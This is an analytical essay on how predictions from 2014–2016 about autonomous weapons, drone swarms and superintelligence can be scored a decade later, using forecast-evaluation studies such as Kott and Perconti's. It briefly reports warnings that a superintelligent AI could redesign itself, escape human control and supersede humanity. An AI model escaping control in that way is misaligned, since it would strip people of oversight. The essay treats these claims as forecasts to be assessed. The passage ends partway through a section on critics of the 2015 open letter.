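# Predictions about military AI and runaway intelligence from 2014–2016, scored a decade later

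## What was predicted between 2014 and 2016, and by whom

Between 2014 and 2016, scientists, entrepreneurs, campaigners, journalists and defence officials made many public predictions about artificial intelligence (AI). Some concerned war: whether weapons would soon choose their own targets, whether armed forces would send out drones in coordinated groups, and whether states would race to build such systems or agree to ban them. Others concerned AI more generally, including that it might help to end disease and poverty, or might improve itself until nobody could control it. These subjects belong to different fields, but headlines often combined them, and sometimes the same funder supported work on both. Elon Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, signed open letters on both. Many of the predictions can now be compared with events.

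### AI and military robots at the time

Much of the period's confidence came from deep learning, a method in which a network of many layers of simple computing units adjusts itself to examples until it gives the right answers. The method had become prominent in image recognition in 2012. In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, by He, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft Research, reported an error rate of 4.94% on ImageNet, a closely watched test in which a program sorts photographs into 1,000 classes and may offer five guesses for each. The reported human error rate was 5.1%, and the 2014 competition winner's was 6.66%.

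The other results that drew attention were in games and came from DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014. Its paper *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, December 2013) described a network that learned seven 1980s video games by trial and error. The network received only the screen pixels, the score, a signal that a game had ended and the list of possible joystick moves, and the team used the same design and settings for every game. The network beat all earlier programs on six of the seven games and an expert human player on three. Some other Atari games took much longer. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), researchers first reported success across a set of 57 in 2020.

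Programmers had long regarded Go as the great remaining challenge among board games. Between 9 and 15 March 2016, in Seoul, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, DeepMind's chief executive Hassabis (2016) wrote that the milestone had arrived a decade earlier than many had predicted.

Military robots were much less clever. Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, analysts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, pointed out in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015) that the drones in the news had little automation. A person flew them by radio and controlled any weapons at all times. Scharre and Horowitz also counted at least 30 countries with defences that could fire by themselves, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles and rockets that arrive too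 fast for a person to approve each shot. A person watches these systems and can shut them down. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, names two early naval examples, Goalkeeper and Phalanx.

A few weapons went further. Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* reported in August 2015 that one drone already on the market could circle over an area and dive at the first radar transmitter it detected.

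### What the main terms mean

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition follows the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the directive that sets American policy on such weapons. Officials kept the definition when they rewrote the directive in 2023, but dropped the word "human" before "operator", as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted. A weapon counts as autonomous because of the task people have handed over to it, and it need not be intelligent. Scharre liked to use the example of a toaster and a landmine, which are both very simple automatic devices, though only the landmine raises the question of whether it is an autonomous weapon.

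Many weapons that look autonomous fall outside the definition. Under the directive, a weapon is "semi-autonomous" if a person picks the target and software then tracks it, times the shot or steers the missile to it. Terminal guidance, which is software that steers a drone over the last stretch to a target, usually falls in this category because in most cases a person has already picked the target.

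Missile defences are the awkward cases. Under the American definition, a weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator can override it, so a Phalanx gun in automatic mode qualifies, and autonomous weapons have existed for decades. Most people who worried about autonomous weapons in 2015 meant a machine that goes out and looks for its targets. Scharre's usage shifted between the two. In February 2015 he and Horowitz wrote that autonomous weapons, whatever the definition, "generally do not exist today". In April he told diplomats that at least 30 nations already had a limited type of them (CNAS, *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, 2015). He did not contradict himself in substance, since he specified both times which systems he meant. But governments had agreed on no common definition, so a statement that such weapons were coming, without further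 detail, could refer to a thirty-year-old gun or to a machine nobody had built.

Human control means a person's real ability to approve, supervise or stop an attack. Specialists describe degrees of control in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for approval. With a human on the loop, it carries on unless someone intervenes. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once it has started.

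Campaigners wanted people to do more than press a button, and from 2013 they rallied around "meaningful human control", a phrase from the British nonprofit Article 36. The phrase appealed to people partly because it was vague. Heather Roff, a political scientist who was trying to define it, told *Popular Science* that everybody liked the sound of it but that its meaning was still an open question. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) proposed three conditions: the operators make informed, conscious decisions; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to judge whether the attack is lawful; and design, testing and training give them effective control of the weapon. The Pentagon preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", which gives commanders more discretion. People often use these phrases interchangeably, as a writer for Just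 Security complained, although some describe what a machine can do and others describe policy.

A swarm consists of many drones that coordinate with one another, rather than each following its own script or pilot. The best-known example of the period is a test over China Lake, California, in October 2016, in which three fighter jets released 103 small drones called Perdix. The US Department of Defense reported that the drones made decisions collectively, changed formation and closed gaps by themselves. William Roper, director of the office behind the project, said they had no leader and no synchronised programme, so the group could adapt as drones joined or dropped out.

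Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the word with a 2014 book of that title. Runaway intelligence is a process that might produce superintelligence, in which AI improves AI, the improved AI does the same work better, and the pace keeps rising. The idea goes back to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and would set off an "intelligence explosion". History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reprints the passage. Someone could expect superintelligence without runaway intelligence if they thought it would arrive slowly, through ordinary human research.

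### Press statements, open letters and defence plans

The predictions reached the public mainly in three forms, and the people behind each wanted something different from their readers.

Well-known people made statements to the press, usually warnings. On 2 December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reports that Hawking, who had motor neurone disease, was answering a question about a new communication system he was trying out, which used a basic form of AI. He named no year, but a warning of this kind does not need one, because its purpose is to make people take a danger seriously whenever it might come.

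Open letters called for action, and their organisers collected signatures to show how many experts agreed. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks to human survival, published two in 2015. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), issued in January after a conference in Puerto Rico, called for research to make AI reliable and useful to society. Galef (2015) announced the letter on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. Four days later Musk pledged $10 million for such research, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of nongovernmental organisations.

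The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), announced on 28 July at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. It predicted that such weapons would be feasible within years. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *2015*, a review of that year, more than 2,800 AI experts signed within days and over 1,800 media articles followed. The predicted timing supported the call for a ban, because anyone who wants to ban a weapon in advance has to persuade governments that it is close but has not yet arrived.

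Defence plans came from officials and advisers who wanted money, or at least priority, for a technology. In August 2016 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, released a study of autonomy. According to C4ISRNET, a military technology news site, the board's study chairs, Ruth David and Paul Nielsen, wrote that autonomy had reached a "tipping point" in value and that the department must take immediate action to speed up its use. The board expected natural language processing and group behaviour with mathematical guarantees in the near term, and machines that understand a teammate's intent in the long term. It also proposed using small swarms as decoys, as jammers and for close-in defence. But because budgets were tight, it recommended experiments and prototypes rather than a major new programme.

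Planners' second argument was that rivals would get the same technology. It appears in the board's study, and Scharre gave a milder version in his speech, where he listed the fear that others might build autonomous weapons as one of three reasons a country might want them, along with speed and the need to keep fighting when an enemy jams the radio link. Pentagon officials also had a strategy to promote. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, was building what he called the Third Offset on the hypothesis that AI would open a new era of teamwork between soldiers and machines.

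### Optimists, the alarmed and the sceptics

The forecasters fall into three groups according to what they expected. One group, the optimists, predicted new capabilities or benefits. Most of the Defense Science Board's study belongs in this group, as does the passage in the January letter that describes an end to disease and poverty as conceivable.

Those who raised alarms feared different kinds of harm. Hawking and Musk, the most famous of them, feared machines that would outgrow humanity. The July signatories feared cheap weapons in the hands of terrorists and dictators. Scharre feared an accident like the one on 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost nearly a tenth of its value within minutes as trading algorithms reacted to one another faster than people could step in. He suggested that autonomous weapons on opposing sides, whose makers would never share their code, might start a "flash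 war" in much the same way.

Sceptics said the worry was premature. Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, told the BBC that people would stay in charge of the technology for a good while. He thought full AI was a long way off, but expected it in the next few decades. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal regarded talk of an AI apocalypse as largely irrelevant and bad for their field, according to *Popular Science*.

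LeCun and Bengio belong to two groups. They doubted that AI would run out of control, but they both signed the July letter and wanted a ban on weapons that choose their own targets. Those views are consistent. Others also didn't fit neatly into one group. General Paul Selva, the second-ranking officer in the US armed forces, worked in a department that wanted more autonomy, but in January 2016 he voiced concern about a "Terminator Conundrum", the problem of an intelligent machine with the power to kill. The *Popular Science* writer had dismissed the campaign for a ban as a waste of time, but in August 2015 he said that he was embarrassed and that a ban was inevitable.

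It is therefore safer to group statements than people. Signatures need particular care because they don't show how much danger the signer expected. LeCun signed the January letter alongside Hawking, Musk, Bostrom and Hassabis, and they could all sign it because it asked only for research.

### The main predictions by date

- 2014: Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that a machine of that kind could escape human control.
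- October 2014: Musk, in a remark the BBC later quoted, called AI "our biggest existential threat".
- 2 December 2014: Hawking said that full AI would redesign itself ever faster and supersede humans. Carpenter expected it within a few decades and bet on a good outcome.
- 11 January 2015: The signatories of the first Future of Life Institute letter foresaw huge benefits from AI, provided that research kept it safe.
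- 13 April 2015: Scharre expected the first autonomous weapons, if anyone built them, to be loitering missiles, adaptive cyber weapons or submarine hunters, and warned of a flash war.
- 28 July 2015: The signatories of the second Future of Life Institute letter put autonomous weapons "years, not decades" away. They thought a global arms race virtually inevitable if any major power pushed ahead, with cheap mass production and a black market to follow.
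- August 2015: Popular Science published the forecast that an international ban was inevitable.
- 2016: AI researchers, in a survey, gave odds and dates for high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- August 2016: The Defense Science Board predicted substantial military value from autonomy across many missions, and its use by adversaries.
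- October 2016: The Perdix test took place. In announcing it, the Department of Defense set a goal of producing the drones in batches of up to 1,000, and Roper said that humans would always remain in the loop.

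## How to turn an old prediction into a claim and mark it

Few of the predictions of 2014–2016 can be checked as worded. Hawking named no year. The July 2015 letter put autonomous weapons "years, not decades" away, which might mean 2018 or 2033. The Defense Science Board foresaw substantial value from autonomy without saying how much. Before anyone can mark such a statement, they have to restate it as a claim with one event, one deadline and one threshold the event must reach to count. Restating takes judgement, and two reasonable people can restate the same prediction differently enough that one marks it correct and the other marks it wrong.

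Scoring old predictions involves these steps, in order: gathering them by a rule, setting aside those too vague to judge, splitting compound sentences, fixing the threshold and the deadline, looking for evidence, giving a mark, and comparing the marks with what a naive guesser would have got. Researchers have done most of this with several large batches of older forecasts. The closest model for military AI is *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), which marked 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. Kott was chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory and Perconti was its director. They checked the forecasts because the Army has to rely on ones with very long horizons. A major American weapons programme takes about two decades from concept to first use, and the science behind it can take another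 ten years. A forecast's horizon is the number of years between the day someone makes it and the date it names.

### Gathering the predictions

The rule for which predictions to include has to be set before the search starts. Otherwise people collect the ones they remember, which are those that now look brilliant or foolish. *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* (Kott, 2019) recalled two that look foolish. In 1945 the American science administrator Vannevar Bush ruled out intercontinental missiles for a long time to come, and IBM's president, Thomas Watson, supposedly expected the whole world to buy about five computers. In 2014 the press celebrated Isaac Asimov's 1964 predictions for their accuracy, although Kott and Perconti knew of nobody who had counted the hits and misses. People also choose examples this way when they argue about forecasting itself. According to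 *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, an essay from the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, believers in long-range forecasting list old forecasts that look prescient, while sceptics list the failures.

Kott and Perconti looked for works published between 1990 and 2000 that described warfare in 2020. They ended up with five sources: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, the papers of an Army planning project, and a war novel by the intelligence officer Ralph Peters. They left out a 1992 assessment that they thought prescient, because it gave no date. Excluding it is a loss, but making exceptions for good forecasts would make the forecasters look accurate regardless of their skill.

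Even with their rule, chance still partly shaped the sample. O'Hanlon's book supplied 33 of the 95 statements they had before merging duplicates, so the final average depends heavily on one author. Some of the 81 statements also contradict each other. O'Hanlon predicted that electromagnetic guns would not be available on ground or air platforms, while Peters put one on an aerial gunship. Nobody could have held all 81 views, so the average doesn't measure any one person's track record.

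Another approach is to choose documents for their quality. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), which Open Philanthropy commissioned, drew 769 forecasts from 16 reports that the funder had picked partly for their analytical rigour. That selection is useful for finding out how well careful people can do. For the predictions of 2014–2016, prominence is the more natural rule, because governments and the public heard the open letters, press statements and defence plans. The result then measures the quality of the public debate, and the best-informed people may have done better in private.

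If nearly every prediction on a list is either a triumph or an embarrassment, the list was gathered badly, because someone left out the dull ones.

### Setting aside the vague ones

Some statements are too vague to mark. Kott and Perconti dropped phrases such as "growing role of information". Open Philanthropy gives a harder case, a 1964 forecast that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The forecast came true early if wide access means thousands of people, but failed if it means billions. A vague forecast can still be marked when every reasonable reading gives the same answer, which is a better test than whether the wording sounds precise.

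When competent assessors disagree about how to mark a prediction, the problem is usually in the claim. In *The Year 2000* (1967), the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century, and Richard Albright later had eight experts rate them. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reports that the experts agreed closely on "direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers" and disagreed most about items like new techniques for keeping fit.

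It is fairer to keep vague statements on the list, marked "cannot be judged", so that readers can see how much of a person's output nobody could ever have proved wrong. Kott and Perconti removed them and gave no count, but that method gives a perfect score to a forecaster who is vague nine times and right once. Accepting vague statements as assessable only postpones the problem. Mullins rejected just eight of the 769 forecasts as unassessable, but of those the team later managed to verify, 41% needed moderate or heavy interpretation.

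### From a sentence to a claim

To illustrate the next steps, suppose a general told a newspaper in 2015, "By 2025 robots could well be carrying our wounded off the battlefield, and soldiers will trust them."

The sentence contains two predictions, one about robots and one about trust. Mullins separated such pairs because a marker might otherwise count the whole sentence as correct when only half of it came true. Judging the prediction about trust would require a survey that nobody may have run, so it will probably be marked "cannot be judged". Splitting too finely, however, can give a forecaster five hits for one idea. Kott and Perconti avoided a related kind of double counting by merging similar statements from different authors. Three of their sources predicted that swarms of armed drones would destroy ground targets, and these count as one prediction.

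If a prediction depends on a condition, a marker has to check the condition first. If the condition never held, the prediction gets no mark. For example, the July 2015 letter said a global arms race was virtually inevitable if a major power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons, so a marker has to check whether one did before checking for an arms race.

Kott and Perconti deleted every caveat like "could well". They changed a prediction that a technology might possibly arrive by 2020, given enough progress in research, into a prediction that it would arrive by 2020. This makes their 81 statements uniform and easy to judge, but it marks a "maybe" as if the forecaster had been certain. O'Hanlon had discussed his uncertainties at length, and Kott and Perconti admitted that they had to ignore all of that discussion. They gave this as one reason for not ranking the forecasters against each other.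 The January 2015 letter called an end to disease and poverty conceivable. Kott and Perconti's rule would turn that into a forecast that both will end, which the signatories never made.

Mullins went to the other extreme. The team compiled a dictionary of forecasters' language in which "may", "could" and "perhaps" mean a probability of 40–60%, and it excluded statements with those words as non-forecasts. It counted "likely" and "should" as "will". Under those rules, what the general said about robots would not count as a forecast. I don't find either solution satisfactory. The least bad option is to keep the caveat in the wording of the claim, so that readers can consider it alongside the mark.

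### Fixing the threshold

A claim about the general's robot can be true at one threshold and false at the next. The lowest threshold is feasibility, which engineers might show by having a machine lift a dummy in a laboratory. The next is a working system demonstrated in a field trial. After that, an army might deploy the robot, use it in combat, or use it so widely that it becomes ordinary.

Kott and Perconti required a technology to reach level 8 on the Pentagon's nine-level readiness scale, one level above a prototype demonstration. At level 8, engineers have built the actual system and qualified it through tests and demonstrations. Level 9 requires successful use on real missions. They also accepted a system that a company offered for sale or that was in operational use as an experiment, in any technologically developed country.

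They had a good argument for not forecasting whether weapons would be used in war. Whether a weapon sees combat depends on whether a war breaks out, and armies often put off buying new equipment until they need it. A forecaster might predict the technology correctly and still be marked wrong because no war broke out in the 2010s where it would have been used. They therefore wrote that technology and politics deserve separate forecasts.

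The argument works for the question Kott and Perconti were asking, but less well for a prediction about war. The general spoke of robots carrying the wounded, and most listeners would take that to mean real casualties. A tested prototype in a warehouse or a product in a sales catalogue would satisfy Kott and Perconti, which is a rather low bar for "entirely true". The threshold should therefore come from the forecaster's own verb where there is one. The prediction in the July 2015 letter was that weapons would become feasible, so it would be unfair to require wide use. A prediction of mass production, however, shouldn't get credit because somebody flew a prototype.

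A marker can test the chosen threshold by moving it up or down one level. If the mark changes, the marker has to record in the table which level they used.

### Fixing the deadline

When a forecast names a year, there are two ways to mark it. Kott and Perconti count it as correct if the technology exists by that year, however early it arrived. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, also judged the timing. According to Kott and Perconti, that study counted a forecast as successful only if the event came within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the year named.

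The general's prediction has a ten-year horizon, from 2015 to 2025. A margin of 30 per cent is three years either side, so the window runs from 2022 to 2028. To compare only the timing rules, this section uses a tested prototype as the threshold for both.

| First prototype passes its tests | Must exist by 2025 | Must arrive within 30% of the horizon (2022–2028) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | True | Failure, three years too early |
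| 2024 | True | Success |
| 2027 | False | Success |

The same forecast gets opposite marks in the first row and again in the third, with the roles reversed.

The better rule depends on what the forecast was for. A planner who needs ambulance robots by 2025 loses nothing if they arrive in 2019. But a planner who expects an enemy weapon in 2025 and faces it in 2019 got bad advice, even though the forecast would get full marks under the simple deadline rule.

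The 30% rule works badly for forecasts that aren't about when something will first happen. Open Philanthropy found two odd results in Mullins's study, which used the same rule. A 1975 forecast described the antennas NASA's deep-space stations would have in 1985. The stations already had them in 1972, so the forecast counted as a failure with an error of 13 years. A 1978 forecast said 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be in registered employment in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which most people would call close, but the forecast failed because employment had reached 55% in 1985, five years early, and the rule allowed an error of only 3.6 years. The rule is even less suited to a prediction that something will not happen, which has no arrival date to measure from.

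When a prediction gives no year, the marker has to supply one. In Mullins's dictionary, "soon" and "coming years" both mean one to five years, the "not too distant future" means six to ten, and "foreseeable" is too vague to use alone. Using a fixed dictionary keeps the marker from reading "soon" as three years for a forecaster they dislike and fifteen for a friend. But forecasters did not have the dictionary when they wrote. By the dictionary's definition of "coming years", the July 2015 letter's deadline would have passed in 2020, while a generous reader of "years, not decades" could wait until 2035. The marker can try both an early and a late deadline, which often give the same mark.

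### Evidence and marks

Kott and Perconti recruited ten assessors, all senior scientists with doctorates and 20 to 30 years' experience. Each worked independently and could skip statements outside their field. Between four and ten assessors judged each statement, for a total of 637 assessments. The assessors had to rely on published information even when they knew or believed that it overstated or understated a technology.

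The assessors could give partial credit, on a scale from 0 (not true at all) through about 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75–0.8 to 1 (entirely true). Kott and Perconti allowed this because what people want changes over a long horizon. If a forecaster said a machine would do two jobs, and armies later lost interest in one of them, the forecast deserves some credit if a machine does the other. The assessors seldom needed the middle of the scale, and 71 of the 81 statements finished at 0 or 1. One exception was the prediction that a combat aircraft would use tilting rotors, which six assessors scored 0.5 and one scored 0. Another was the prediction that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned, which six scored 1, one scored 0.7 and one scored 0.

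Where assessors differed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view rather than the average, giving extra weight to whoever knew the field best and to clear published evidence. This avoids an average, such as 0.6, that no assessor believes, but it leaves the final decision to the two people running the study.

The mean score over all 81 statements was 0.76. Forecasts about information scored much higher than forecasts about physical things. The 38 statements about sensing, command and control, and cyber and electronic warfare averaged 0.87. The 43 about weapons' effects, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65, and the worst group, weapons that hit targets in direct view, averaged 0.50. The gap between information and physical forecasts is unlikely to be due to chance. Its p-value is 0.0044 if half-true statements count as successes and 0.035 if they count as failures.

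Albright had found the same pattern in a quite different set, Kahn and Wiener's 100 forecasts. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in every other field. Eight experts graded the forecasts on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?", and about 45% passed overall. Forecasts about business computing did well, while those about human hibernation did badly. Albright suspected that in 1967 anyone could already see computers getting steadily better and cheaper. That might fully explain the pattern, but Kott and Perconti thought the reasons were far from obvious.

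The 0.76 warrants some caution. All ten assessors were civilian employees of the US Army, which develops many of these technologies, and their judgements supported a conclusion convenient for the laboratory, that long-range forecasts can guide research spending. Nothing suggests that anyone marked dishonestly, but no outsider repeated the exercise, and people who have spent 25 years on a technology may be quick to call it ready. The paper also came out in 2018, two years before the forecasts fell due. Forecasts about systems that already existed were settled by then, but a missing system could still appear in time, which would make a forecast that it would exist right and a forecast that it would not exist wrong.

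The looser measures need even more care. Kott and Perconti also reported that 81% of the statements were at least half true and that 89% pointed to a promising direction for research. A technology can be a promising direction for research for forty years without ever arriving, and its forecaster would be right the whole time on the 89% measure. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) puts accuracy at "76% or better", depending on the definition.

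Mullins applied a stricter standard of evidence. Researchers looked for at least two independent sources for each event, and a senior analyst checked their work. As a result, they could verify only 57% of the assessable forecasts, and they left the rest out of the results. If it is easier to find evidence that an event happened than that it didn't, leaving those forecasts out makes the forecasters look more accurate than they were.

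Five marks are enough for the predictions of 2014–2016: came true, partly came true, did not come true, not yet due, and cannot be judged. The cut-off is early December 2026. "Partly came true" replaces Kott and Perconti's fractions, and it is useful only if the marker says which part is missing. "Not yet due" prevents forecasts with late deadlines from being judged too early, but a forecast with no fixed date could keep that mark for ever.

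These marks apply only to predictions that somebody made, so a forecaster who foresaw ten minor gadgets but missed the most important weapon of the age would score 100%. Kott and Perconti regarded this as a far more serious limitation than the others, since a country that fails to see a weapon coming may meet it first in an enemy's hands. The remedy is to also list the developments that turned out to matter and check whether anyone predicted them. Without a list of missed developments, it would be hard to say which errors recur.

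### Comparing with a baseline

We can't tell whether 0.76 is good from the number alone, because some things are easy to predict. Kott and Perconti's list includes the forecasts that computers would be widely used on the battlefield and that tanks would be no lighter than in the 1990s. Someone who predicted only things like that could have a perfect record without any foresight.

A baseline is the score that a simple method would have got on the same claims. Open Philanthropy suggests polling broadly educated people at the time or extending the existing trend in a straight line. Another option is to compare specialists with generalists. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2023) did this with probabilities that forecasters had given in 1988 and 1997 for events up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear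 weapons, but not at predicting whether borders would move.

Blind chance is the lowest baseline, but it is tricky to calculate. Mullins assumed that an event was equally likely to fall in any of 59 years. For a ten-year forecast, the 30% rule accepts seven of those years (the target year and three on each side), so a random guess succeeds about 12% of the time. For a 30-year forecast, it accepts 19 years, and a random guess succeeds 32% of the time. Averaged over horizons from 1 to 36 years, a random guess succeeds 21% of the time. That average depends heavily on the window, falling to 8% if the rule allows 10% of the horizon on either side and rising to 60% if it allows 100%.

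Forecasts from trends in numerical data succeeded 49% of the time and forecasts from expert opinion 17%, compared with that 21% for guessing. The statistical test checked whether a method was significantly *worse* than guessing. Expert opinion was not, but that doesn't show it was better, so the test doesn't support Mullins's conclusion that every method beats an uninformed guess. Open Philanthropy was also not convinced by the chance baseline.

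The two studies that used the 30% rule also got different results for long horizons. Fye and colleagues found success rates of 38–39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and only 14% beyond that, according to Kott and Perconti's summary. Mullins, who co-wrote that paper, later found 33–37% at ten years or more, with no decline as the horizon grew. So the strict timing rule explains only part of the gap between 14% and 76%. The studies also marked different forecasts about different subjects, and I doubt that anyone can separate these causes with the published data.

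The most useful baseline for a claim about the 2020s is usually a 2015 forecast that things would go on as they were. By 2015, at least 30 countries already had defences that could fire by themselves, so a forecast that some countries would have them in 2025 deserves little credit.

### When the forecaster gave a probability

All the methods so far treat a forecast as a yes or a no. If the forecaster stated a probability, there is a better tool, the Brier score. It is the average of the squared gaps between the probabilities and what happened:

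Brier score = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] ÷ n

Here p is the stated probability, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and n is the number of forecasts. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 90%, 60% and 20%, and only the first one happens. The squared gaps are (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. They add up to 0.41, so their average is 0.137, which is better than the 0.25 the forecaster would have scored by giving every event 50%.

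Removing the caveats, as Kott and Perconti did, turns the forecasts into yes, yes and no. Two out of three are still right, but the gaps are now 0, 1 and 0, and the score is 0.333. This change alone takes the forecaster from better than a coin flip to worse than one.

The score also rewards honesty. A person who thinks an event is 60% likely can expect a score of 0.24 by saying so, against 0.40 by claiming to be certain. But the score can't compare people who answered different questions. Open Philanthropy points out that sports forecasters may have better scores than people who forecast rare disasters simply because sport is easier to predict.

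If a prediction has no stated probability, p has no value, and guessing one from the wording is risky. Open Philanthropy repeats a story from Tetlock and Gardner about the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. Before the invasion, the American military chiefs told President Kennedy that the plan had a "fair chance". The man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one *against*.

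Kahn and Wiener's 100 forecasts show how much the guess can matter. They wrote that a responsible person could argue "a great likelihood" for each one, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser thinks they expected at least 90 of the 100 to come true, but he also considers a milder reading in which a great likelihood means something like 65–90%. With 45 forecasts correct, giving each a probability of 90% produces a Brier score of 0.45, and giving each 65% produces 0.29. The first is far worse than the 0.25 they would get by giving every forecast 50%, and the second is slightly worse. The two scores differ only because of how a reader interprets "a great likelihood".

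The 2016 survey of AI researchers gave odds and dates, so we can score its answers with the formula as those dates pass, but we can't score Hawking's warning this way because it gave neither.

### Hindsight and self-marking

Anyone who marks an old prediction knows what happened afterwards, and that affects how they read it. The 1964 forecast of a central data store sounds like the internet today, but at the time it may have sounded like a large government filing system. Hindsight can also make a forecast seem stupid. Researchers on Mullins's study found another 1964 prediction, that soldiers would carry a lightweight rocket-type weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had appeared in 1942. They concluded that they were probably misreading it, and that the forecasters must have had something more specific in mind than the words now convey.

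The best protection is to write the claim and choose its threshold before looking at the outcome. Nobody can fully do that with famous events, but a marker can print the original words beside the claim, and register the method publicly in advance, as Mullins did.

Most forecasters never mark their own forecasts. *How accurate are your forecasts* (2009), an article for professional futurists, lists some of the reasons. The forecasts often belong to clients and stay confidential. Clients also act on a forecast soon after they get it, so hardly anybody asks later how it turned out.

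In 2015 Peter Singer and August Cole published *Ghost Fleet*, a thriller about a war between the United States and China that drew on research into real technology. In *Ghost Fleet, Ten Years Later* (Singer and Cole, 2025), an interviewer asked them which of its predictions had proved most prescient and which had not developed as they expected. For the first, they mentioned closer military ties between China and Russia, increasingly autonomous drones, the US Navy's retirement of its railgun programme "too early", and an eccentric, space-obsessed billionaire who inserts himself into national security. They named no prediction that had failed. They did volunteer that the novel contains little about information warfare and political division inside America, which they put down to a lack of room.

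*Ghost Fleet* may well have predicted a great deal, but the interview doesn't show how much, because it lists hits without giving the total number of predictions. A novel contains hundreds of details, and after ten years some of them will resemble the news. The billionaire is memorable because he is one of those details. Calling the railgun "too early" is an opinion that no event could confirm. These problems are not specific to fiction. Kott and Perconti put 12 statements from Peters's novel through the same process as the think-tank report, and someone could do the same with *Ghost Fleet* by listing every technology in the book before checking any of them.

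Marking your own forecasts on a regular schedule is better than looking back on them in an anniversary interview. Stratfor, a company that sells geopolitical forecasts, published *Grading Our 2025 Annual Forecast* (2026) on 2 January and promised to cover its misses as well as its successes. Because it marks its forecasts every January, it can't wait for a flattering moment, but it still decides what counts as a miss.

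## Were autonomous weapons feasible "within years, not decades"?

The July 2015 open letter stated that AI had reached a point where armed forces could deploy autonomous weapons "within years, not decades". Its example was an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who meet set criteria. The full text, on the Future of Life Institute's website, excludes from its definition cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones for which humans make all the targeting decisions.

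The signatories predicted only that an armed force could deploy an autonomous weapon by the deadline if it chose to. They called deployment feasible "practically if not legally", so a weapon that would break the laws of war still counts.

A newspaper reader in 2015 could easily have understood that such weapons would soon be in use, so this section looks beyond feasibility to whether they were demonstrated, fielded, used in combat and widely used. The generous deadline is July 2035, twenty years after the letter. The strict one is July 2025, because someone who hears "years" probably expects fewer than ten.

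### How long others expected to wait

Stop Killer Robots (2015) lists Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, among the notable signatories. Russell had published nearly the same sentence in *Nature* in May 2015. He argued there that machines could already fly, see, navigate and plan, and that engineers only had to combine these abilities.

Others expected a longer wait. Human Rights Watch wrote in *Losing Humanity* (2012) that full autonomy could come in 20 to 30 years, though some experts thought it would be sooner. Like Russell, the organisation wanted a ban, so supporters of a ban did not all give short estimates. General Selva, who coined the term "Terminator Conundrum", said in 2016 that the United States was about a decade away from having the technology to build a robot that could decide by itself whom to kill. According to The New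 York Times that October, he added that the country had no intention of building one.

### The critics and the reply

The first complaint was about the definition of an autonomous weapon. A week after the letter, Popular Science asked how a ship's Phalanx gun differed from a drone that hunts radars, and which of them a ban would cover. By then, Heather Roff had spent six months building a database of partly automated weapons to help settle such questions.

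*On the Autonomy and Threat of “Killer Robots”* (Ganascia, Tessier and Powers, 2018) gave a fuller critique. It argued that on a loose definition, autonomous weapons had existed for some time, such as a laser-guided missile that holds on to its target. It also pointed out that the signatories had left out the part of the Pentagon's definition about weapons that an operator can override.

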